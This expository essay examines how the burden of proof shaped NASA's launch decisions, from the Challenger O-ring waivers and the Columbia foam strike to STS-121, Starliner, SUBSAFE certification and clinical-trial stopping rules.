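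The comparison with Russian roulette is weaker after 24 successes than after one. With a one-in-six chance of death each round, a player would survive 24 rounds only about 1.3 percent of the time, so 24 successful launches are strong evidence against a risk that high. But that evidence applies to the next launch only if conditions are similar, and Challenger's launch was much colder than the earlier ones.

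Feynman also disputed the claim in Thiokol's telefax that an O-ring could tolerate three times the erosion seen on 51-C. NASA had called this a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, but if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor. The formula engineers used to predict erosion was also imprecise, with some measurements twice the predicted value. Blow-by had shown, too, that a ring could fail to seal without eroding through.

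Feynman's account of the main engines shows how the burden of proof on those who want to proceed can weaken when people relax the standard of proof. NASA seems to have begun with a rule that two sample engines must run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. It later applied the rule to separate parts. NASA still had to certify a set of turbine blades, but the limit became the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, which was when the earliest cracks had appeared. Managers argued that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them before a blade broke. Feynman conceded that this might be true but asked how well anyone knew it.

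### Who benefits from a missing test

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people collect. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that cold adds 11 percentage points of risk, and otherwise it adds nothing. With the same break-even risk of 0.1 percent, launching without a test does as much expected harm as 11 delays. A test that settled the question would reduce this to the harm of a tenth of a delay, because NASA would delay only if the result was bad. Anyone who would otherwise launch, and who cares about the crew as well as the schedule, should want that test.

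A manager who cares only about the schedule would avoid the test when the burden of proof is on stopping, because the launch is certain to go ahead without the test and running it creates a one-in-ten chance of a delay. When the burden is on proceeding, the same manager would ask for the test, because nobody can launch without it and running it creates a nine-in-ten chance of launching.

By January 1986, Thiokol's engineers still lacked measurements and putty tests they had sought. There is no good evidence that anyone withheld these to protect the launch schedule, and money, time and other work could explain why they were missing. But on the night of the call, the missing results weakened only the engineers' case, because they needed them to support a delay.

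Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, gives a more deliberate example in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. According to Jones, the predicted risks of the Apollo Moon program were so appalling that managers ended the analysis to avoid alarming the public. The shuttle's designers then accepted a high risk that nobody had calculated. This may help explain why NASA had so few numbers, but the paper's title is too strong, because Marshall and Thiokol already knew about the defective joint and could have fixed it without a risk analysis of the whole shuttle.

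After the accident, NASA began experimenting with probabilistic risk analysis. Benjamin Buchbinder, who managed the program, told IEEE Spectrum that the method's real value was in understanding a system's weaknesses, and that it could detect common-cause failures, in which one condition disables several parts. Cold was a possible common cause because it stiffened both the primary O-ring and its backup.

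Requiring managers to show that a launch is safe gives them a reason to run tests, but they may still choose easy ones. In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) recommend having independent experts look for ways a plan could fail, since an organization is unlikely to correct errors it does not look for. They describe a military and civilian advisory group, set up in 1952, that wanted engineers to run new electronics for thousands of hours in heat, cold and vibration, so that weak parts would fail before production. But their claim that NASA's turn to efficiency "virtually guaranteed" Challenger's destruction goes beyond the evidence, because even that morning the shuttle was more likely than not to survive.

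NASA already had something like this for the shuttle's software. Feynman reports that a separate group tested the programs as if it were a customer and took an adversarial attitude towards the people who had written them. NASA treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and only about six had been found. He thought this system was of the highest quality and saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found in NASA's handling of the boosters and engines.

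Independent checking can discourage informative tests. In a theoretical model by Câmara (2023), one party chooses an experiment, another privately sees the result and can misreport it at a cost, and a principal can audit the report. Efforts to prevent misreporting often conflict with efforts to encourage informative experiments. The principal does best to give design and analysis to different people and to accept an imperfect system for preventing or detecting tampering. The model was not built around engineering tests, but the same concern applies to them, because people who expect any bad result to count against them may prefer a test that reveals little.

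### How many people should be able to stop a launch

An organization can also reduce missed warnings by giving more people a veto. If everyone must approve a launch, each additional reviewer may catch a danger that the others missed but may also stop a safe launch. Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) builds on Martin Landau's argument that overlap and duplication can make organizations more reliable. It models both missed warnings and false alarms, and applies the model to NASA before and after the accident.

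An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose each reviewer approves 20 percent of dangerous launches and objects to 10 percent of safe ones, and reviewers make mistakes independently. One launch in 100 is dangerous, and going ahead with a dangerous launch adds 11 percentage points of risk. The last column gives the average harm from mistakes per launch, measured in delays, again treating a delay as a thousandth as harmful as the loss.

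| Who must approve | Missed warnings, share of dangerous launches | False alarms, share of safe launches | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Both of two | 4% | 19% | 0.23 |
| All of three | 0.8% | 27% | 0.28 |
| Any two of three | 10% | 3% | 0.14 |
| Any one of three | 49% | 0.1% | 0.53 |

In this example, a second veto is worth adding, but a third causes more loss through needless delay than it prevents. Letting any two of three reviewers approve a launch works better than either and produces fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* studies the full range of structures between highly centralized and highly decentralized ones and proves that fallible people can be arranged to maximize reliability. But the best arrangement depends on how likely a launch is to be dangerous. If one launch in ten were dangerous,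 requiring all three approvals would cause a loss equivalent to 0.33 delays per launch, compared with 1.16 for any two of three.

NASA's four approval levels did not work as a series of vetoes on 27 January. Officials at the top two levels never heard about the O-ring dispute, and Marshall's approval was not independent of Thiokol's.

Extra vetoes also help less when every reviewer puts the burden of proof on stopping. If four reviewers each object only to near-certain failure, and so approve 80 percent of dangerous launches, 41 percent will get past all four. A single reviewer from the table, who approves 20 percent, would let through about half as many.

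In a later book, Heimann tested his theory on NASA and the FDA, where a false alarm can keep a useful drug from patients. Such harm is easier to notice than the benefits of caution. With two vetoes, the example produces about 180 needless delays for every disaster averted. This is worthwhile if a disaster is a thousand times as bad as a delay, but managers see every delay and can rarely identify the disaster that did not happen. After a long run of safe flights, they may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the reviewers are too cautious. That could contribute to what Heimann (2005), in *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies*, calls "cycles of failure," in which organizations that run dangerous technologies suffer repeated catastrophes.

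## How earlier successes moved the burden: O-ring waivers and the loss of Columbia

NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 to faults that had already damaged earlier shuttles without destroying them. In both cases, its rules required someone to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Each safe return made that requirement easier to meet, and engineers who later became alarmed had to argue that the damage was dangerous even though NASA had approved flights despite it for years.

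### Flying on a single seal

Under NASA's requirements of June 1977, every shuttle system except the main structure, the heat protection and the pressure vessels had to be "fail-safe," meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely if any single part failed. When Marshall conceded in December 1982 that the booster joints had no reliable backup seal, the boosters no longer met that requirement. NASA could have stopped flying until it had a better joint, but it waived the requirement instead.

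Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, seven days before the sixth shuttle flight. Aldrich and a colleague told the Rogers Commission that NASA had approved it so the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection. He said that people in the program thought of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had."

Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, had written the justification for relying on one O-ring. He cited the Titan III's record, leak and pressure tests, and ground firings. But in the same document he reported a new measurement suggesting that the secondary ring would stay in contact with the metal after all. Glynn Lunney, who managed the program at Level II when NASA granted the waiver, testified that he still expected two working seals unless the parts' dimensions happened to combine badly. Hardy, Mulloy and Lovingood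 thought so too, although the official entry contained no such exception.

NASA therefore had a written waiver that justified flying with one seal, while many people at the agency believed the joint had two. Managers could respond to concerns about the primary O-ring by citing the secondary as a backup, and if anyone doubted the backup, they could cite the waiver.

### How damage became the yardstick

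On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches off a primary O-ring, the deepest erosion anyone ever found in a field joint. Nobody reported this at the top-level review for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

Mulloy later used the same figure to show how safe the joint was. He compared it with the 0.125 inches missing from a ring in the cutting tests and told the commission that the margin was about two and a half. (Thiokol's managers had a larger margin in mind during the caucus, because Mason's figure of 0.038 inches for the worst erosion left out the second flight.)

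The margin had once been much thinner. After gas damaged a field joint and a nozzle joint on 41-B in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring had sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches cut away. Based on that 5 percent margin, Marshall recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches," and the top-level review approved the next flight.

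Some people were unconvinced. Keith Coates at Marshall wrote to Hardy that Thiokol's plans for resolving the problem were "very weak." George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, warned Mulloy that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's and suggested a panel to study the putty. In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan the next month but did not give its final answer until the headquarters briefing of August 1985.

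The table traces the damage using the Rogers Commission's flight-by-flight history. The nozzle joint, where the motor met its nozzle, had its own pair of O-rings.

| Flight | Damage | How NASA and Thiokol dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight. |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | They set a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches and accepted erosion within it. |
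| 51-C, January 1985 | Blow-by in two field joints, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | They called it an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy." |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A nozzle primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary lost 0.032 | They blamed the leak check and raised its pressure. |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Blow-by in two field joints, and nozzle erosion | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight. |

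Thiokol's analysis also got shorter as it moved up the organization. After 51-C, Mulloy asked for a full account of every case of erosion, and the analysis reached Marshall's shuttle office as an 18-page briefing that mentioned the cold. By the top-level review on 21 February 1985, it was a single page that did not mention temperature. That page also relied on redundancy, which NASA had officially stopped claiming more than two years earlier.

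Meanwhile, the leak check was making the damage more common. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad O-ring. Higher pressure made the check more reliable but blew holes in the putty. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent at the original pressure to 56 percent after the first increase and 88 percent after the second. Mulloy and Russell both told the commission that they had known about this effect.

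### A launch constraint waived six times

On 25 June 1985, Thiokol opened the joint from flight 51-B and found that the primary ring had eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum, which was the accepted limit. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but this one never did. In July, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on all later flights.

Formally, such a constraint put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly, but Mulloy, who had waived it for six flights in a row, described something weaker. He said it required him to "address" the damage at each readiness review and show whether it was within the experience base. Rogers asked whether "address" meant "think about it," and Mulloy said no, it meant presenting the data.

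Mulloy did have a technical reason. The leak check on 51-B had used the lower pressure, so the putty could have hidden a ring that was incapable of sealing, and all later nozzle joints would be checked at the higher pressure. But gas had also passed the primary rings of nozzle joints on 51-G in June, and did so again on 61-B in November, after checks at the higher pressure. Sally Ride also asked him why he still trusted the erosion calculation for the field joint if it had failed for the nozzle joint. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the stronger leak check. That addressed one explanation for the failure, but the field joints still had no constraint of their own.

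NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of this one, or of the waivers, when they reviewed Challenger's last flight, so they could not ask whether the evidence justified the waivers.

The headquarters briefing on 19 August 1985 was the best chance to stop the flights. It described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" and recommended reducing joint rotation as soon as possible, yet it also concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission found that the briefing contained enough detail to require corrective action before the next flight. Instead, a task force worked on the joint while flights continued. Thiokol had 43 design ideas for the field joint by the end of August, but on 1 October Ebeling began a report to McDonald with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. In December,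 Thiokol reported that it had run one hot-gas test and probably needed to redesign the test chamber.

That month, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Russell drafted 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, and McDonald sent Marshall the formal request on 10 December. When Rogers asked why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy and Wear testified that the entry was an error and that they had rejected the request. But because of the entry, nobody from Marshall's quality staff raised the constraint in the reviews for Challenger.

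### Normalization of deviance

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how people gradually come to treat an anomaly as normal. First, something happens that the design did not allow for. Engineers work out how much of it the system can tolerate, and managers accept it up to that limit and launch. If the shuttle comes back, the successful flight supports the limit, and people judge the next anomaly against the last one instead of against the original design.

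The burden of proof shifted as managers accepted more erosion. After the second flight, anyone who thought it safe to fly with erosion that the designers had ruled out should have had to explain why. By 1985, managers were asking whether the latest erosion was worse than what they had already accepted. Someone who wanted to fly needed only to show that it was not, while someone who wanted to stop had to explain why several earlier reviews had been wrong.

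Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, contrasts her account with the common story that managers under pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. In Vaughan's account, honest managers who followed the procedures could still have launched. Boisjoly's testimony gives her some support. He said that the secondary ring's chance of sealing in the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances," and by normal he meant within the flights they already had data for. He objected to the cold launch, but he was reasoning from the same baseline as Mulloy. McDonald, who argued hardest at Kennedy against the launch, had signed the request to close the O-ring problem seven weeks earlier.

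The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it excuses too much. Not everyone came to see the danger as normal. Marshall's engineers warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure" in a January 1978 memorandum. On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that it had been a mistake to fly without fear of failure, and that if the 51-B failure happened in a field joint, the outcome would be a "jump ball." Managers who receive such warnings can still choose to act on them, and it is a weak defense that their colleagues had become used to the damage.

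Vaughan's explanation fits the period up to early 1985 well, when the limits had at least some analysis behind them and most of the objectors also agreed to fly. It fits less well after 51-B, because by then a primary ring had failed completely, and Mulloy himself called the damage to the secondary a new event that "we certainly did not understand." Waiving a constraint six times after that looks more like a choice than a habit, even if nobody thought it reckless.

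Not every accepted deviation is a case of normalization. All complicated machines depart from their design somewhere, and engineers are often right to accept it. It matters whether they accept it because they have learned what causes the problem and how bad it can get, or because the last flight returned safely. The calculated limit of 0.090 inches was an attempt to learn how bad the problem could get, but it held only if the ring sealed. After 51-B showed that a ring might not seal, NASA needed a new reason to fly the field joints but mostly reused the old one.

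### Why a near miss feels like a success

Research on near misses suggests why people find it hard to see a warning in a flight that ends well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In one study they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and much worse after a failure, even though the manager in the near miss had avoided failure by luck.

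Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People in that group tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and argue that a near miss lowers the felt risk without changing the calculated risk.

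A made-up example shows how much it matters how a flight is recorded. Suppose a joint is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound joint lets gas past on 2 percent of flights and never causes a disaster. A flawed joint lets gas past on 20 percent of flights, and a tenth of those leaks are fatal. Then suppose a shuttle returns with soot behind the O-ring.

- If managers record only that the shuttle returned, the chance that the joint is flawed barely changes, from 50 to 49.5 percent.
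- If they also count the soot, it rises to 90 percent.

The same flight is very slight evidence of safety in the first case and strong evidence of danger in the second.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied choices about hazards such as a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. Near misses made people complacent when people saw them as disasters that had not occurred, but encouraged precautions when people saw them as disasters that had almost occurred. This is encouraging for anyone who writes problem reports, since "the primary ring failed and the backup was burning" describes 51-B as accurately as "the joint held." Because the experiments concerned individual choices about short scenarios, they cannot show that NASA's managers took false comfort from the damaged flights, but they make it more believable.

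### Columbia and the foam

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 on mission STS-107. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. NASA (2013) notes in a case study that nobody on the ground or on board noticed the strike until a routine review of launch photographs the next day. The shuttle stayed in orbit for more than two weeks. On 1 February, as it returned, hot air entered the wing through the damage and melted the structure from inside. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, and all seven people on board died.

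After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip that limited how far the joint could open. The Rogers Commission had also recommended a headquarters office with direct authority over safety, a policy for imposing and removing launch constraints, and recordings of readiness reviews and Mission Management Team meetings. NASA set up the office, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that it did not provide an independent check on the shuttle program. Safety staff at the centers still depended on the program for much of their funding.

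The rule for handling problems was strict on paper. If managers labeled an event an "In-Flight Anomaly," a named part of NASA had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. As with the launch constraint on the boosters, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to launch. The original design did not permit the tank to shed any foam.

Foam nevertheless came off on flight after flight. The piece that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over a fitting that held the front of the orbiter to the tank. The ramp had lost foam on at least six earlier flights. After the first known loss, in 1983, managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the orbiter's tiles, though nobody had corrected the cause. After a 1992 loss led to the largest area of tile damage up to then, one NASA office called the foam an "accepted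 flight risk" and another said it was not a safety issue. These claims are very different, because an accepted risk is still a risk. Managers later closed some foam anomalies by calling them "in-family," meaning within the range of past experience. The Rogers Commission had criticized the same habit in the tracking of O-ring damage.

The last warning came in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, when a piece of the ramp about a foot long struck a booster on STS-112. NASA's photo analysts recommended labeling it an In-Flight Anomaly, as managers had labeled every earlier ramp loss they knew about. This time the program's managers declined, which removed the duty to prove that the foam was harmless. Instead, they gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause. The action did not have to be complete before the next launch, and managers let its deadline slip until after Columbia's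 flight.

Shuttle managers still discussed the foam at the readiness review for the next flight, STS-113, on 31 October. The tank project argued that foam had never caused damage that threatened a flight, that experienced workers had applied it, and that the chance of losing more was "no higher/no lower than previous flights." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that one could as easily say the chance was just as high as before. Two of the project's other statements, that the ramp's design had not changed, were false.

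The headquarters safety office, which was created to question the program, gave it a reason to fly by estimating a 99 percent chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The office had left out some of the known losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never lost any foam. The board put the actual rate at about one flight in ten. At that rate, the chance of losing foam on at least one of the next two flights was 19 percent, compared with about 2 percent on the safety office's figure.

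Pressure to keep to the schedule made the weak argument more attractive. A long delay to STS-113 would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its limit and endangered a deadline for adding a major section to the station. The shuttle had also flown safely 87 times since Challenger. By the formula for a run of successes, that record is still consistent with a risk of disaster as high as about 3.4 percent per flight, but it probably reassured people more than any figure on the slides did.

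### The requests for images

After photo analysts found the strike, engineers wanted to know exactly where the foam had hit. The front edges of the orbiter's wings were reinforced carbon panels, and tiles covered much of its underside, some in more vulnerable places than others. Columbia carried no robot arm with a camera, and the crew could not see the damaged part of the wing from inside. But the military had telescopes and satellites that could photograph a shuttle in orbit.

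The investigators' account, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, describes three requests for images and lists at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. The first request went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to obtain military images. Two more followed on 21 January, one from a manager at the shuttle's main contractor and one from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage. Hale and another manager began to approach the Defense Department. On 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked who needed the pictures, found no formal requirement for them and stopped the request.

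The requests for images had gone through informal channels and never reached Ham as a formal requirement, so no one at NASA had turned down a well-argued case for them. The assessment team took the cancellation to mean that it had to show a "mandatory" need. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers wanted images to assess the damage, but first had to use their assessment of the damage to prove that they needed images. The journalist Furniss reported that Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, also told Congress that bureaucracy had prevented NASA from accepting an offer of pictures from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency.

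The Columbia Accident Investigation Board stated the general problem more directly than the Rogers Commission had in its findings on the O-rings. According to Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia*, the board found that managers required engineers to prove that the strike had endangered the flight, when they should have required proof that the shuttle was safe. Lund had made the same complaint about the Challenger teleconference, but this time an official inquiry made it. The board also applied Vaughan's idea of normalization to both accidents. This corroborates her idea less than it seems to, because she wrote most of the chapter comparing them.

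The engineers' analysis also helped reassure managers. They used a program called Crater, which estimated damage to the tiles from the size and speed of the debris. It had been tested only on pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. For the carbon panels, they used a similar method based on tests with ice. It predicted a hole if debris struck at more than 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam struck a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that the foam would not break through because it was less dense than ice.

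These arguments were reasonable guesses about conditions that nobody had tested. Because managers asked for proof of danger, the weakness of this analysis counted against the people who wanted to look. If managers had asked for proof that Columbia could return safely, the same weakness would have been a reason to get the pictures. The team also never fully explained its assumptions and doubts to the Mission Management Team.

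On 21 January Ham reread the case for flying after the STS-112 foam loss and wrote to her boss, Ron Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." But she was mainly concerned about the next flight, which NASA would have to delay if it could no longer justify flying with foam losses. At that morning's meeting she had said there was not much they could do about the damage to Columbia.

NASA had once been quicker to inspect a damaged orbiter. In December 1988, debris struck Atlantis during launch, and on the second day Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The commander said the orbiter looked as if somebody had blasted it with a shotgun. It had lost a tile, and a thick aluminum plate that happened to be underneath may have kept hot air from burning through. Because Atlantis returned safely, the flight could be counted as another success.

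### The price of a look

Stopping Challenger would have meant canceling a launch. The engineers who worried about Columbia were asking only for photographs, which would have taken some military telescope or satellite time and perhaps a little of the crew's time, so the threshold for agreeing should have been lower. Suppose getting the pictures was a tenth as bad as delaying a launch by a day, and the delay is, as before, a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and crew. If the pictures gave NASA a one in ten chance of preventing the loss, they were worth getting as long as the chance of fatal damage was above 0.1 percent. The engineers should not have had to show that a hole in the wing was likely.

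The calculation depends on whether NASA could have acted on what the pictures showed. If nothing could have saved the crew, pictures would have been useful only for later flights, and Ham would have had a fair reason not to pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a rescue by Atlantis, which NASA was already preparing for its next mission, would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognized the damage early. NASA studied that possibility only after the accident, at the board's request.

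## Requiring proof of safety first: how it works and what it costs

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked outside NASA for organizations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. It chose the US Navy's submarine safety program, the Navy's nuclear reactor program, and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force. In all three, the people who want to proceed must produce evidence, and someone outside the project judges whether it is good enough.

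### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-diving test off Massachusetts, with 129 people on board. NAVSEA (2025), the Navy command responsible for building and maintaining ships, attributes the loss to uncontrolled flooding that took the submarine below the depth its hull could withstand. According to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef, the Navy immediately restricted the depth of all its submarines until it understood what had happened. Two months after the accident, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program to prevent flooding and help submarines recover from it.

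Under SUBSAFE, those who build or overhaul a submarine must show that its design, materials, fabrication and tests meet written requirements. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. A separate organization checks compliance, and program managers cannot relax a requirement unless both that organization and the Navy's technical authority agree. Mulloy, by contrast, imposed the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters and then waived it himself for six flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's requirements were as clearly documented as the Navy's but easier to waive.

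A submarine without certification can sometimes still go to sea under restrictions. When SUBSAFE began, the Navy limited each submarine's depth and maneuvers until it passed an independent recertification. This gave the Navy a third option besides full approval and a complete ban, since submarines could keep working within limits that the existing evidence supported.

The program's quantitative safety assessments are deterministic, so engineers check whether a part meets a fixed requirement instead of calculating how often it will fail. The program does not require anyone to estimate the chance of losing a submarine. Rear Admiral Todd Weeks, who oversaw the Navy's strategic submarines, said that to certify means "to guarantee as meeting a standard." The value of that guarantee depends on the standard, but an inspector can check whether the standard has been met.

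Weeks also said the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The Navy lost USS Scorpion in 1968, five years after the program began, so his claim implies Scorpion was not certified. The record is impressive, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from certification, because the Navy also strengthened its training and changed its designs after Thresher.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the reactor program had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the formula for a run of successes, this rules out an accident rate above about one in 1,800 per reactor-year, at 95 percent confidence. The Aerospace Corporation's record is harder to interpret. The Air Force launches it verified had a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, but the two groups may also have differed in their rockets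 and budgets, not only in who checked them.

The reactor program's leaders also taught that if nobody offered a minority opinion, management itself had to examine the question critically. Reinartz, by contrast, took silence on the Challenger teleconference as agreement.

Certification can be expensive. USS Boise, an attack submarine, returned from its last deployment in 2015 and needed an overhaul, but no shipyard could take it. According to Army Recognition, Boise lost its SUBSAFE certification in 2017 and could no longer submerge. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the Navy awarded a $1.2 billion overhaul contract in 2024. In April 2026 the Navy decided to retire the submarine instead. *Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up* (Talcott, 2026) reported that the Navy had by then spent almost $800 million and completed 22 percent of the work. The shortage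 of shipyard space caused most of this waste, but SUBSAFE prevented the Navy from hiding the shortage by sending Boise to sea with its overhaul overdue.

### Two no-go votes on STS-121

In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to a shuttle launch. NASA and its contractor would hold the other two, so the safety office could stop any flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that an independent office needed the authority to halt launch preparations, though it did not think the proposal was a perfect solution. In 2006 NASA launched a shuttle after its safety chief and chief engineer had both voted against the launch.

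The flight was STS-121, the second after Columbia. NASA had removed the foam ramp that led to the loss of Columbia, but its engineers were worried about the ice-frost ramps, foam covers over 37 metal fittings on the external tank. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reported that the largest piece known to have come off one weighed about 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. Engineers could not prove that larger pieces were impossible, according to Spaceflight Now. They tried a new design, but a large chunk blew off it in a wind tunnel, so managers kept the old one.

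NASA formally classed the hazard as "probable/catastrophic," which made the risk unacceptable for the shuttle program. At the flight readiness review in June 2006, Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted no-go. Both signed the certificate of readiness, but they first crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centers that also considered the risk unacceptable. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch.

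O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, mainly because they thought the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew. If foam badly damaged the shuttle, the astronauts could stay on the space station until another shuttle collected them. There was also nobody left to appeal to within the agency. O'Connor told reporters that a dissent normally led to another review at a higher level, but Griffin had already attended this review and formally accepted the risk.

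The process was much better than the one that launched Challenger. Aldrich and Moore had never heard about the O-ring dispute, whereas Griffin heard the objections from the people who held them and took responsibility for the decision. But the no-go votes could not stop the launch on their own. Nobody had shown that the ramps met the program's risk limit, and the launch went ahead because a more senior official was allowed to accept a risk above that limit.

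Griffin did so because he disagreed with the classification and because the shuttle had to finish building the station before it retired in 2010. He knew he was risking the shuttle program, since he also said he would not want to continue it after another major accident.

The plan to shelter the crew on the station reduced the risk to them, but it was the weakest part of the case. It depended on finding the damage in time and on keeping nine people alive there, which O'Connor called "a real stress" in *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*. The rescue shuttle would also have had the same ice-frost ramps, because NASA would not have had time to change them. O'Connor acknowledged to Harwood that launching that shuttle would have required a serious discussion.

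Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned safely, but that is almost no evidence about whether O'Connor and Scolese were right. "Probable" described the chance of a catastrophe over about 100 flights with the same ramps. If it meant at least an even chance, the risk on each flight could have been as low as 0.7 percent, and the dissenters themselves should have put the chance of a safe return at 99.3 percent. Over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned, though, the same risk would have added up to about 11 percent, which is a good reason to object to flying an unchanged design. NASA could learn more from measuring the foam that came off than from the safe landing.

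### Starliner returns without its crew

NASA was stricter in August 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule had taken two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on 5 June for a test flight meant to last 8 to 14 days. Its thrusters malfunctioned during the approach, and it lost some of its ability to maneuver before regaining control and docking. Engineers spent the following weeks reviewing the flight data and testing thrusters on the ground.

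Boeing judged the capsule safe enough to bring the astronauts home, but NASA announced on 24 August that it would return the capsule empty and bring them back in a SpaceX capsule, citing the remaining uncertainty and the lack of agreement among its experts. NASA could decide this without anyone showing that the thrusters would fail, because those who wanted to put the crew on board had to show that the thrusters would work well enough, and they had not persuaded the people who had to approve it. In an email quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Mark Nappi, who ran the program at Boeing, told staff that NASA's choice was "not the decision we had hoped for."

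Starliner landed safely in September, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. But NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that the crew module had a new and unexpected propulsion failure on the way down and re-entered without full backup for its thrusters. Boeing had been right that the capsule could land, but it had not identified everything that could go wrong. The decision was sound even without this evidence, because NASA had another way to bring the crew home. Waiting for it kept the astronauts in orbit for about six more months and caused Boeing some embarrassment.

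The episode does not prove that NASA had learned to demand evidence of safety. In February 2026, NASA published an independent team's investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Administrator Jared Isaacman acknowledged that NASA had accepted the capsule and launched people in it. He also said that the agency's wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigators had found leaders "overly risk-tolerant" and that nobody had yet identified the root cause of the thruster problem.

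The debate over the return was also disorderly. According to The Independent's *Spacecraft that left astronauts stranded in space*, investigators heard about shouting matches between Boeing and NASA officials. Scientific American adds that people outside Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program felt excluded. The meetings sound worse than the Challenger teleconference, which most witnesses remembered as civil, but this time the unresolved doubt kept the astronauts off the vehicle.

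### Stopping a clinical trial

Medical researchers often require weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. An independent monitoring board reviews the results while the trial is running and advises whether it should continue. The board can act on signs of harm that are too weak to establish scientifically that the treatment is harmful. The people testing a new treatment must show that it works, and inconclusive results are not enough.

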